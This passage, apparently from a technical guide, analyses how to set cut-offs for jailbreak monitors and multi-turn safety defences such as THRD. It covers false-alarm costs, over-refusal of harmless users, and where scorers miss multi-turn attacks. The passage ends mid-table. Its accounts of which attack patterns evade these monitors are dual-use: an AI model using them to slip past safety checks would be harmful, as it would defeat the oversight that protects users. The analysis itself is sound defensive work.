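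Setting the cut-off on real users' prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent, but it then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average detection rate over 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5 to 57.0 per cent. When false alarms were limited to 1 per cent, no detector that reads internal states caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average, although the best AUROC was 0.962. AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including many that flag far too much to be usable.

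These averages can also hide a steep trade-off. MTK caught 11.4 per cent of one kind of attack on Llama-2 when it flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6 per cent. An operator who limited false alarms to 5 per cent because it is a round number would miss most of these attacks to avoid about two percentage points of false alarms. The cost rule would favour the lower cut-off, which flags 7.6 per cent, if such attacks were common or harmful enough. Plotting both error rates near the proposed limit would show this trade-off.

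A cut-off chosen on real conversations from one service may flag a different share of those from another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1 per cent of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The same cut-offs flagged 2.0 to 3.6 per cent of messages from LMSYS, another public collection. An operator should therefore set the cut-off on its own traffic and check it again when its users or products change.

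### How Google DeepMind weighted its errors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how Google DeepMind set the cut-off for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with these weights:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks

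Their reasons are that attacks are very rare, the system should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, and occasional flags on harmless security questions are acceptable.

Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these weights apply to error rates and not to individual errors, they already include the base rate, so the heavier weight on false alarms doesn't necessarily put users' convenience above preventing cyberattacks. Under the cost rule, 5 / 50 = π × K / (1 − π), where π is the base rate and K is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. The weights treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as bad if one in 10,000 is. The paper doesn't give the base rate it assumed, so readers can't work out K.

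The weight of 2 had no effect on the cut-off, because the data used to choose the cut-off contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The harmless security questions appeared only in training and in the final test. The weight therefore affected how the classifiers compared, but not how often the chosen one would flag a security professional.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks were getting through. They report results for both. These are the error rates of the probe they selected for further experiments:

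| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False alarms on harmless multi-turn security conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as narratives | 42.5% | 69.6% |

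The cut-off may not explain all of the difference. For each weighting, the researchers trained every type of probe 100 times and kept the version with the best weighted score, so the two columns may describe different versions of the same type of probe.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack and the rest are ordinary. Over a million prompts, the lower weight would avoid about 4,900 false alarms but miss about eight more attacks, so it would be the better choice only if a miss were less than about 600 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator would probably find this more useful than a comparison of weights of 1 and 5, because it describes what would happen to users and attackers.

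The weights also affected which classifier ranked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers instructed to classify prompts directly, has no adjustable cut-off, so its error rates were the same in both comparisons. It ranked first when misses had a weight of 5 and eighth when they had a weight of 1. Under the lower weight, a simpler probe ranked third despite missing 92.2 per cent of attacks that came with very long texts. Because a classifier can get a good weighted score while missing nearly all attacks of one kind, the separate error rates are worth reading too.

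Earlier in the project, Kramár and colleagues ran an automated search for better probes using different weights, 200 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 4 for missed attacks. They also tried fixed limits on false alarms, but found the results confusing because a tiny change in a classifier could put it over the limit. The researchers revised the weights after seeing the results. This isn't necessarily a fault, but it means the weights express a judgement about which results were acceptable and are not measurements of harm that other developers can copy.

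### What each error costs, and who pays

K depends first on what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, starts with how much a jailbreak adds to the tools already available to an attacker. If it adds nothing, it gets the lowest grade regardless of any other factor. In one example, a model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would get the lowest grade today because every security scanner detects it. The harm from a miss can therefore fall even when the model and the message stay the same. Each grade is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so a single K for all cyberattacks would average over very different harms.

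Misuse of biology has some of the worst possible outcomes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The strict cut-off on biology let people use the model for everything else during that time, a benefit that the cost rule leaves out.

Many missed attacks do much less harm. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of users, found that many people attempt jailbreaks to explore a system's limits, for entertainment, or to get information it has refused them. A missed attack also does no harm if the model refuses anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that monitors caught a larger share of the harmful requests the model refused than of those it answered. An operator should therefore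 calculate the miss rate only for attacks that would otherwise succeed, which will often be higher than the rate for all attacks. The harm from missing an early turn in a longer attack also depends on how likely later checks are to stop the attack without evidence from that turn.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system in which a lightweight classifier sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Because a flag from the first classifier doesn't cause a refusal, they could set it to flag about 10 per cent of traffic. They set the second classifier, which can cause a refusal, to flag only 0.1 per cent of WildChat conversations. A later version of the system flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic overall, compared with 0.38 per cent for an older system. If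 one exchange in 10,000 was an attack, at least four-fifths of the later version's flags would have been false alarms.

THRD's permanent refusal makes a false alarm much more harmful. If a false alarm on the third of ten harmless messages blocks the rest of the conversation, the user loses eight answers instead of one. In the invented example, an operator with a K of 50 for single refusals would then have a K of about 6, and the least harmful policy would be to ignore even a score of 5. This calculation overstates the case against permanent refusal, because the rule also stops real attackers from trying again, which makes each correct alarm more valuable. Still, an operator who adds such a rule needs to check whether the old cut-off is still right.

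False alarms also affect some users more than others. The Gemini probe in the table flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary prompts but 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions, so someone who works in security would see far more false alarms than most people. The low weight of 2 for false alarms on security questions doesn't necessarily mean that Kramár and colleagues value those users less. The weights apply to rates, so if every false alarm counts equally, a group that sends one twenty-fifth as many prompts should get one twenty-fifth of the weight. But the average false alarm rate over all traffic can be low even if a small group can hardly use the product for its work.

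Anthropic openly accepted more false alarms when it tuned Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's cyber classifiers block a larger "safety margin" of probably harmless requests than those for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, a new classifier blocked that method in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 include penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, among the activities it expected to block. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing is part of security workers' daily work, and that whether a use is proper or criminal depends on who is asking and with what authorisation. A scorer that sees only the message can't determine either of these.

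A very small share of traffic can also include most of what one profession needs. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that its restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company had first hidden the restrictions from users, then apologised and made them visible, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false alarm harms a user more than a visible one, because a user who knows about it can rephrase the request, switch to another model or complain.

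Better classifiers can reduce these harms without changing K. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Researchers in fields such as virology and toxicology still got the weaker model. The company's September release, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*, reduced cyber interventions in its coding tool by about 60 per cent per session, partly because the company decided to allow searches for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction came from changing the definition of an attack rather than from more accurate detection.

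Anthropic offers verification programmes for professionals whom the safeguards still affect, and approved users get looser restrictions. The cost rule supports loosening them if attackers are rarer among approved users than among everyone else. In the invented example with K = 100, lowering the base rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent raised the best cut-off from 2 to 5 and reduced the share of harmless turns flagged from 40 to 1 per cent.

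## How a scoring error passes through a pipeline

A scoring error affects the user only if it changes what the system does. THRD uses a short formula to combine the score with the results of two other checks from the previous turn, so anyone can work out which errors change the outcome and at what point in a conversation.

### THRD's decision step

At each turn, THRD calculates a total F:

F = R + Λ(R) × Ω, where Λ(R) = 1 − (R − 1)/4.

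R is the assessor's score for the current message, from 1 to 5. Ω combines two verdicts from the previous turn. The Historical Context Analyzer checks the conversation for signs of escalation, and the Response Evaluator judges whether the model's last reply helped a possible attack. Λ is the weight on these verdicts. It falls from 1 when R is 1 to 0 when R is 5, so the verdicts count most when the current message looks harmless.

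Ma and colleagues combine the verdicts as

Ω = √(α × J_h² + β × J_r²),

where J_h is the verdict on the history, J_r is the verdict on the reply, and α and β set their relative importance. With equal weights, one strong verdict raises Ω more than two weak ones with the same sum. The table below states each threshold in terms of Ω itself, so it holds for any α and β. It applies THRD's two cut-offs, 2.0 for a normal answer and 3.5 for a refusal.

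| Score R | Total F | Normal answer | Constrained answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + Ω | Ω up to 1.0 | Ω from 1.0 to 2.5 | Ω above 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 + 0.75Ω | only if Ω = 0 | Ω up to 2.0 | Ω above 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 + 0.5Ω | never | Ω up to 1.0 | Ω above 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 + 0.25Ω | never | never | always |
| 5 | 5 | never | never | always |

Because history can only add to the score, strong earlier evidence can make up for a score that is too low, but nothing can correct one that is too high.

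### What a one-level error does

At the start of a conversation there is no earlier evidence, so Ω is 0 and F equals R. Scoring a message 4 instead of 3 then turns a constrained answer into a refusal, and scoring it 3 instead of 2 turns a normal answer into a constrained one. Confusing a 1 with a 2, or a 4 with a 5, doesn't change the type of response.

As suspicion builds up, the boundary for refusal moves down the scale:

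| Evidence from the previous turn | THRD refuses from |
|---|---|
| Ω up to 1.0 | a score of 4 |
| Ω above 1.0, up to 2.0 | a score of 3 |
| Ω above 2.0, up to 2.5 | a score of 2 |
| Ω above 2.5 | any score |

A scorer that often confuses 2s and 3s does little damage in an opening message, but five turns later those errors may determine which users are refused. Testing the scorer only on single messages shows how well it separates 3s from 4s, but could miss the errors that matter most in long conversations. A better test would take messages from different points in real conversations and measure accuracy at the score boundary that applies at each point.

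Earlier evidence also shrinks the effect of a scoring error on the total. The formula can be rearranged as

F = R × (1 − Ω/4) + 5Ω/4,

so a one-level error moves F by 1 − Ω/4. That is a full point when Ω is 0, but only half a point when Ω is 2. The smaller movement doesn't always protect the user. At Ω = 1.5, a 2 gives a total of 3.125 and a 3 gives 3.75. The totals are close together, but one brings an answer and the other a refusal.

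If Ω reached 4, every message would total 5 whatever its score. Above 4, messages with lower scores would get higher totals. At Ω = 5, a message scored 1 would total 6 and a message scored 5 would total 5. Whether Ω can get that high depends on α, β and the range of the two verdicts. The reversal wouldn't change any decision, because THRD already refuses everything once Ω exceeds 2.5, but it would mislead anyone who used F to rank conversations for human review.

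### Errors that reach later turns

Both verdicts in Ω come from the previous turn, so the assessor is the only one of the three checks that can affect the current decision based on the current message. If the assessor scores an attack's decisive request as 1, even an Ω of 2.4 brings the total only to 3.4, and the model answers under constraints. The other two checks can respond to that request only at the next turn, after the model has replied. The constraints and the model's own training may still prevent harm, but THRD runs no further check before the user reads the answer.

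If an early message gets too low a score, the history check still reads it, because that check covers the full conversation, including messages that the assessor rated harmless. This limits the damage that Ma and colleagues describe, in which an insensitive scorer leaves later stages with less evidence.

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) show how much a check can depend on earlier messages. They trained a model to detect unsafe conversations and to mark the parts of the user's messages that count as evidence. They then deleted up to 15 per cent of the user's words in 182 unsafe conversations. Deleting marked words only from messages before the final request changed 35.7 per cent of the model's verdicts from unsafe to safe, while deleting words only from the final request changed 2.2 per cent. The conversations were mostly synthetic, and the same model both marked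 the words and gave the verdicts, so the exact figures may not hold for another check.

A low early score does more damage when it leaves the reply check switched off, which can change the outcome of a later turn even if that turn is scored correctly. In an invented example with α and β both set to 1, the third message of an attack should score 3 but scores 1, so the reply check stays off, although the model's reply contains something useful to the attacker. The history check returns a verdict of 0.8. The fourth message correctly scores 3, and the total is 3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.4, which leads to a constrained answer. If the reply check had run and also returned 0.8, Ω would have been about 1.13 and the total about 3.57, enough for a refusal.

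Running the reply check after every reply would fix this weakness, because a low score could no longer switch the check off. This would add little time. Ma and colleagues found that one call to the check takes less than two seconds, out of a total of about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen2.5-7B and 22 with Llama-3-8B. But running the check more often would also give it more chances to raise false alarms.

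THRD also adds a penalty when risk seems to be rising from turn to turn. The rule, as Ma and colleagues print it, applies even to three equal scores in a row. A nurse who asks three questions about drug doses might get a 2 each time, and the system would treat this steady conversation as escalating. At a score of 2, any positive evidence turns a normal answer into a constrained one, so even a small penalty could change the response.

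Scoring errors can also remove the penalty. If the nurse's first question had wrongly received a 3, the scores would be 3, 2 and 2, a falling sequence. The same mistake in a real attack would make the conversation appear to be calming down. Requiring the score to rise by at least one level over the three turns would avoid penalising steady conversations, but would miss attacks that stay at a moderately suspicious level.

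### Attack results and ablations

Ma and colleagues tested THRD against two automated multi-turn attacks. Tempest searches a tree of possible conversations, and X-Teaming uses several language models to plan and adjust an attack. THRD reduced the attack success rate to between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent across both attacks and both test models.

To find out which parts of the system produce this result, they removed them in turn. This kind of experiment is called an ablation. They ran it with X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B, using harmful requests from the HarmBench collection:

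| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Assessor only | 33.30% |
| Without the history check | 26.07% |
| Without the assessor | 25.37% |
| Without the reply check | 17.07% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.15% |
| Full system | 1.59% |

The assessor alone prevents about three-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, leaving an attack success rate of 33.30 per cent. The two other checks do slightly better without it, at 25.37 per cent. The full system does much better than either arrangement, which suggests that the assessor catches many attacks that the other checks miss, and vice versa.

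The result without the assessor gives a rough idea of how much damage missed signals could do at worst. An assessor that gave every message a 1 would leave the decision to the other checks, much as removing it does. One-level errors should do less damage, but Ma and colleagues don't test them. An experiment that shifted a random share of scores up or down by one level would directly measure how errors pass through the system.

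THRD stops some attacks only when the history and reply checks are both running. Removing the history check alone raises attack success by 24.48 points, and removing the reply check alone raises it by 15.48. Removing both raises it by 31.71 points, less than the sum of about 40, because the sum counts twice any attack that succeeds when either check is missing. An operator could expect to gain less than 15.48 points from running the reply check after every reply, because the ablation removed it from every turn, not just from those with low scores.

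SAGE, the single-message defence, wrongly refused most of XSTest's harmless prompts on both models, yet Ma and colleagues report that it "fails catastrophically" against X-Teaming. A defence can therefore react to nearly every alarming phrase and still miss attacks whose individual messages contain none. Making such a scorer more sensitive would add false alarms without necessarily catching more of these attacks.

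These results come from two small models released in 2024, and Ma and colleagues report each result as a single figure without error bars. The largest gaps in the table are too wide to be chance, but the order of the middle rows could easily change in a second run. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks designed against THRD's prompts or scoring might do better. An attacker who knew the scoring formula would have a clear target, and neither Tempest nor X-Teaming was built with that formula in mind.

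### Does the exact formula matter?

Ma and colleagues also tried other versions of Λ, using Tempest and 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. "No decay" always gives earlier evidence full weight, and "half" always gives it half weight. "Inverse decay" reverses THRD's rule, so earlier evidence counts most when the current message looks risky. The middle columns, calculated from the formulas, show how much evidence leads to a refusal under each version. In every version, a score of 4 or 5 leads to a refusal regardless of the history.

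| Version of Λ | Refusal at R = 1 | Refusal at R = 2 | Refusal at R = 3 | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decay (THRD) | Ω > 2.5 | Ω > 2.0 | Ω > 1.0 | 0.57% | 0.85% |
| No decay | Ω > 2.5 | Ω > 1.5 | Ω > 0.5 | 0.32% | 1.91% |
| Half | Ω > 5.0 | Ω > 3.0 | Ω > 1.0 | 1.14% | 1.96% |
| Inverse decay | never | Ω > 6.0 | Ω > 1.0 | 0.69% | 1.93% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to the choice of formula. Their results don't support their other conclusion, that linear decay is the most consistent across the two models. For any given score and evidence, "no decay" produces a total at least as high as linear decay, so it refuses whenever linear decay does and should let through no more attacks. Yet on Llama-3-8B its attack success rate was more than twice as high. Some of the difference could arise because the attack reacts to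 what the system does, but chance is a more likely explanation. A gap of about one percentage point in this test is therefore probably noise, and linear decay differs from every other version by about that much or less.

The sample is also too small to support such fine distinctions. If one of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 5 per cent. The reported rates include fractions of a per cent, so each request must have been counted more than once, but repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent.

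The same caution applies to the three alternatives that Ma and colleagues tried for Ω. A weighted sum of the two verdicts let through 0.25 per cent of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.53 per cent on Llama-3-8B. Taking only the larger verdict let through 0.83 and 1.15 per cent, and a geometric mean 0.47 and 1.79 per cent. In another experiment, they shuffled the conversation history before passing it to the history check. Attack success rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent on one model and from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent on the other. They conclude that the check uses the order of events, which may well be true, but a rise of about half a point is weak evidence for it.

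Under inverse decay, a message scored 1 can't trigger a refusal, however suspicious the history, and a message scored 2 would need an Ω above 6. Attack success still stayed below 2 per cent, so nearly all of Tempest's attacks must either have included a message that the assessor rated 3 or higher or have failed for some other reason. They hardly tested the case where Λ matters most, when a harmless-looking message follows a suspicious history. X-Teaming would probably be a better test, because about a quarter of its attacks succeeded when the history check was removed.

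Ma and colleagues report only attack success for these versions. XSTest couldn't have shown a difference in false alarms, because it tests single messages, for which all the formulas give the same total. "No decay" needs only half as much evidence as linear decay to refuse a message scored 3, so it could cause many more false alarms in long harmless conversations, which the published results wouldn't show.

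### The threshold sweep

In a separate analysis, Ma and colleagues varied the cut-off on F. They counted an attack as successful if the total at its last turn fell below the cut-off, and a harmless prompt as over-refused if its total was above it. Over-refusal was near 100 per cent at a cut-off of 1.0, but below 20 per cent on both models at 2.0.

Ma and colleagues conclude that avoiding false alarms is harder than detecting attacks, because fewer than 3 per cent of attacks succeeded even at the lowest cut-off. But detection is easiest at that cut-off, 1.0, because F is never below 1 and the system therefore flags practically everything. A low attack success rate at a high cut-off would be better evidence. THRD's main results provide some, because the system let through no more than 4.0 per cent of attacks with a cut-off of 3.5.

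In the sweep, more than 80 per cent of harmless prompts had a total score of 2 or lower. Under THRD's rules, these prompts get a normal answer when they open a conversation. Later in a conversation, a harmless message with a score of 2 gets a constrained answer if either of the other checks reports anything. The over-refusal measured in the sweep is therefore closer to a minimum for real use than to an average.

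Ma and colleagues say they chose the cut-offs of 2.0 and 3.5 based on this sweep. If they measured over-refusal on the same prompts they used to choose the cut-offs, the rates they report are probably somewhat too low. The sweep also doesn't account for how much harm either error does, so other operators have no reason to adopt the same values.

### How false alarms add up over a conversation

A scorer that rates every turn has a new chance to raise a false alarm each time. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of n turns is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

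| False alarms per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

In the invented example used to explain the cost rule, a cut-off of 5 flagged 1 per cent of harmless turns and a cut-off of 4 flagged 5 per cent. Lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 would therefore raise the share of harmless ten-turn conversations with a false alarm from 9.6 to 40.1 per cent. To keep that share at 1 per cent, the scorer could flag only about one harmless turn in 1,000.

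Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Subramanian and colleagues tested their model on 587 harmless conversations that they had designed to resemble attacks. It wrongly marked 731 of 3,683 user turns (19.8 per cent) as evidence. If these errors had been independent, about 75 per cent of the conversations would have contained at least one. Only 42.2 per cent did, and those conversations had about three errors each.

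The errors cluster partly because the model reads each turn in the context of the whole conversation, so a single misunderstanding can affect several turns. A scorer like THRD's, which sees only the current message, has less opportunity to repeat a mistake in this way, but the subject and vocabulary are still the same at every turn. Subramanian and colleagues used a simple list of risky words as a comparison. At its most sensitive setting, the list flagged 84.4 per cent of the harmless conversations in one part of their test data and 24.8 per cent in the other, largely because the harmless conversations in the first part shared more vocabulary with attacks.

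When false alarms cluster among certain users, fewer users get one, but those who do get more of them. Suppose 1 per cent of all harmless turns are flagged, and all of these flags fall on the tenth of users who work on sensitive subjects. Those users face a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per turn. Over ten turns, 65 per cent of them will get at least one false alarm, and nobody else will get any. The overall share is 6.5 per cent, lower than the 9.6 per cent expected if every harmless turn had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flagged.

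Errors can also become more frequent as a conversation goes on. *Beyond Over-Refusal* tested four models on 30 harmless scenarios with 20 prompts each, giving the models up to four of their own previous replies as context. The models refused more often at later turns. The paper's explanation is that the replies gradually depart from what is expected in the scenario, and each new reply builds on the earlier departures. The test measured the models' own refusals, not the errors of a separate scorer, but any check that reads earlier replies could have the same problem. In THRD, errors in one turn can also affect the next in another way. A mistaken medium score can turn on the reply check, and if that check also makes a mistake, the next turn starts with a higher Ω.

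An operator can avoid assumptions about independence by counting whole conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and choose the cut-off on a sample of complete sequences. If k of n safe sequences trigger an alarm at some point, a cut-off is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

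where ε is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1 per cent, at most nine may contain an alarm. With fewer than 99, no cut-off qualifies, because the sample is too small to support so strict a limit. The method then picks the most sensitive cut-off that passes. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible samples, provided that future conversations resemble those in the sample. A stricter version guarantees the limit for a chosen share of samples, for example 90 per cent, at the price of a less sensitive cut-off.

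Schirmer and colleagues tried this on conversations in which people had attempted to make a model misbehave. At each turn, the guard model Llama Guard scored the conversation so far. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the system caught less than 80 per cent of the unsafe conversations. In their second test, on single exchanges, a scorer trained for that kind of data caught nearly all the unsafe ones. Choosing the cut-off on whole sequences controls how often harmless users trigger an alarm, but it can't make a weak scorer more accurate.

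A five-level scale gives the operator only a few cut-offs to choose from, and as the invented example shows, neighbouring ones can produce very different false-alarm rates over a whole conversation. A cut-off of 5 may keep the rate well below the limit while a cut-off of 4 puts it far above, with no cut-off in between. In THRD, the total F takes more values than the assessor's score once there is a history, so an operator could set the cut-off on F instead.

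### Permanent refusal

Ma and colleagues justify permanent refusal on the grounds that attackers respond to a refusal by rephrasing the message or approaching the subject from another side, and some of these attempts work. In the ablation, removing permanent refusal raised attack success from 1.59 to 5.15 per cent. The rule also cuts short every harmless conversation in which the system mistakenly refuses a message, so the whole-conversation count, which measures the share of such conversations, is especially relevant.

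It is easy to underestimate how many answers harmless users lose by looking at a per-turn rate. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless turns, independently, and conversations last ten turns. Users lose an average of 0.1 answers per conversation, but this rises to about 0.53 if the system refuses every turn after its first refusal.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many answers harmless users lose for each attack the rule prevents. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a million conversations contain 1,000 attacks, and permanent refusal prevents about 36 of them from succeeding. Harmless users lose about 430,000 additional answers, or roughly 12,000 for each attack prevented. On a service where one conversation in ten is an attack, the loss falls to about 110 answers per attack prevented. The benefit figure comes from one attack on one small model, and the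 error rate is assumed, so the calculation can only show the order of magnitude. It suggests that the rule makes sense mainly for services that face many attacks or where a single attack could have very serious consequences.

Ma and colleagues concede that the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose systems, and for these they suggest recovery mechanisms that are reversible or take uncertainty into account. THRD's formula offers one way to account for uncertainty. A refusal with R = 4 and Ω = 0 rests on a single reading of a single message, like the one about killing a frozen process. A refusal with R = 3 and Ω = 1.5 also has support from at least one other check. The system could make only the second kind permanent and let the user continue after the first. Nobody seems to have tested how many of the 3.6 points this would preserve.

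The rule's protection also ends with the conversation. An attacker can open a new one, where Ω starts at 0 again. A harmless user can do the same, but loses the work done in the old one, which may be an hour of coding.

Repeated refusal may not reduce risk in some settings. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which studies emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, finds that when refusals are repeated word for word, the conversation stalls and the user either escalates or leaves. It recommends following a refusal with repair, such as acknowledging the user's point of view or offering a constructive next step. This advice suits a distressed user better than a determined attacker, who would use the continued conversation to try again. A first-line scorer usually can't distinguish the two.

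Mishra and colleagues list several responses between answering normally and ending the conversation: warnings, added friction, a record for later audit, and a stricter policy for the rest of the session. They also point out that deployed systems often end a session only after repeated violations. Under the assumptions above, a rule that ends a conversation after one refusal would end 9.6 per cent of harmless ten-turn conversations, while a rule that requires two refusals would end 0.4 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller because false alarms cluster. In the test by Subramanian and colleagues, affected conversations averaged about three mistaken flags each, so a second flag would often have followed the first.

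## Adding up weak scores over several turns

An attack whose messages all score 2 out of 5 never reaches a refusal cut-off of 3.5. But harmless users may rarely send four such messages in a row, so a system that remembers earlier scores could catch the attack. Ma and colleagues chose a five-level score for THRD partly so that later stages could add up finer differences. Whether adding up scores can correct for a scorer that rates early turns too low depends on how the system combines them and on whether attacks still score differently from harmless conversations.

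### Why an average isn't enough

The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted average, perhaps with more weight on recent turns. Let M be the highest turn score in the conversation, and let every weight wᵢ be positive. Since no score sᵢ exceeds M,

Σ wᵢsᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢM = M × Σ wᵢ,

and therefore Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≤ M.

If every turn scores below the cut-off, the average does too, however long the attack lasts. Corll tested a weighted average on nine handmade attacks, giving the last turn twice the weight of the first. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, below the cut-off of 0.7, although every user turn contained a suspicious phrase.

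The proof matters only if the average has to reach the same cut-off as a single turn, and an operator could set a lower cut-off for the average. Averaging can distinguish a persistent attack from one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, contrary to Corll's argument that both get the same score. With the same weights, four turns at 0.5 average 0.5, while three clean turns followed by a 0.5 average 0.17, so a cut-off of 0.4 would separate them. But an average can't measure an attack's length, because two turns at 0.5 and twenty turns at 0.5 give the same result.

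### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds to it. The system compares each message with lists of phrases in several categories, such as attempts to give the model a new role (worth 0.5) or false claims of authority (0.3). A turn's score is the sum for the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The conversation's score, also limited to 1, is

peak + ρ × (share of turns with a match) + δ × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses,

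where ρ is 0.45 and δ is 0.15. There is a bonus of 0.2 if the score keeps rising over at least three turns, and one of 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The system blocks the request at 0.7 or above.

Suppose four turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with matches in two categories. The peak is 0.5, half the turns match, and there is one category beyond the first, so the total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875. The system blocks the conversation, although the weighted average of its scores is only 0.23.

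The formula has the same weakness as the average because it uses the proportion of turns that match, not their number. Twenty matching turns out of twenty therefore score no higher than two out of two, and harmless turns lower the proportion. The repetition bonus alone can trigger a block, which could affect someone who resubmits a long paragraph several times with small changes.

In Corll's test, this formula had a recall of 90.8 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1.20 per cent. The false alarms came from real ChatGPT conversations that contained listed phrases, often in role-play or creative writing.

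Besides the nine handmade attacks, Corll constructed 179 that repeated phrases from one category, 300 that combined categories, and 100 that escalated after harmless opening turns. These patterns correspond closely to the terms that the formula adds to the peak. The recall therefore shows that the formula recognises the patterns it was designed for, but gives little evidence of how often real attackers follow them. Corll also says that the final test and the tuning used separate data, but the plot of the tuning results shows the same numbers of conversations and the same error rates as the final test. If the data were the same, the results are probably slightly too good.

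False alarms could also be more common in live use than in tests. The formula is meant for a proxy, a program that inspects every request on its way to the model, so the system would recalculate the score at each turn. If the second turn of a harmless conversation scores 0.5, the total reaches 0.725, which is enough for a block. With no further matches, the total falls to 0.61 by the fourth turn, so a test that scores only complete conversations would miss this false alarm.

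### Why recall can jump

Corll tried values of ρ from 0.15 to 0.65. When ρ rose from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4 to 89.8 per cent, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 1.11 to 1.19 per cent. That meant about 73 more attacks caught and about eight more false alarms.

The jump occurs because only a few scores are possible. Two of the categories are worth 0.3, so an attack that matches one of them at every turn has a total of 0.3 + ρ. Raising ρ from 0.375 to 0.400 raises that total from 0.675 to exactly 0.7, the cut-off, so all these attacks reach it at once.

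A scale from 1 to 5 has few levels too. If many attacks score 2 on every turn, a small change in how the system adds up scores could determine whether it catches nearly all of them or none. An operator who tests only a few settings might choose one just short of such a jump, so it is worth testing closely spaced values and choosing one with some margin.

Even at ρ = 0.45, one missed signal can hide an attack in these low-scoring categories. In a conversation of eight turns or fewer, a single turn without a match keeps the total below 0.7. Such attacks account for 39 of the 54 that Corll's system missed.

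Corll chose a ρ of 0.45 because it gave the best F1 score, which depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Raising ρ to 0.6 would increase recall to 95.9 per cent and the false alarm rate to 1.51 per cent. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the cost rule favours this change when a miss is more than about 61 times as bad as a false alarm.

### CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is an older method that does account for length. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for continuously inspecting industrial production, where a machine may start to make slightly worse parts without any single part being clearly defective. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to conversations.

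They first convert each turn's risk score r, a number between 0 and 1, to log-odds:

Λ = log(r / (1 − r)).

They then subtract a baseline κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), with G₀ = 0.

The system raises an alarm when G reaches the threshold A. G cannot fall below zero, so a long harmless opening cannot lower it far enough to hide a later attack.

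In this invented example, κ is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk score of about 0.10, and the alarm height is 4. The log-odds are rounded to one decimal place.

| Turn | Attack: score | Attack: Λ − κ | Attack: total | Harmless: score | Harmless: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
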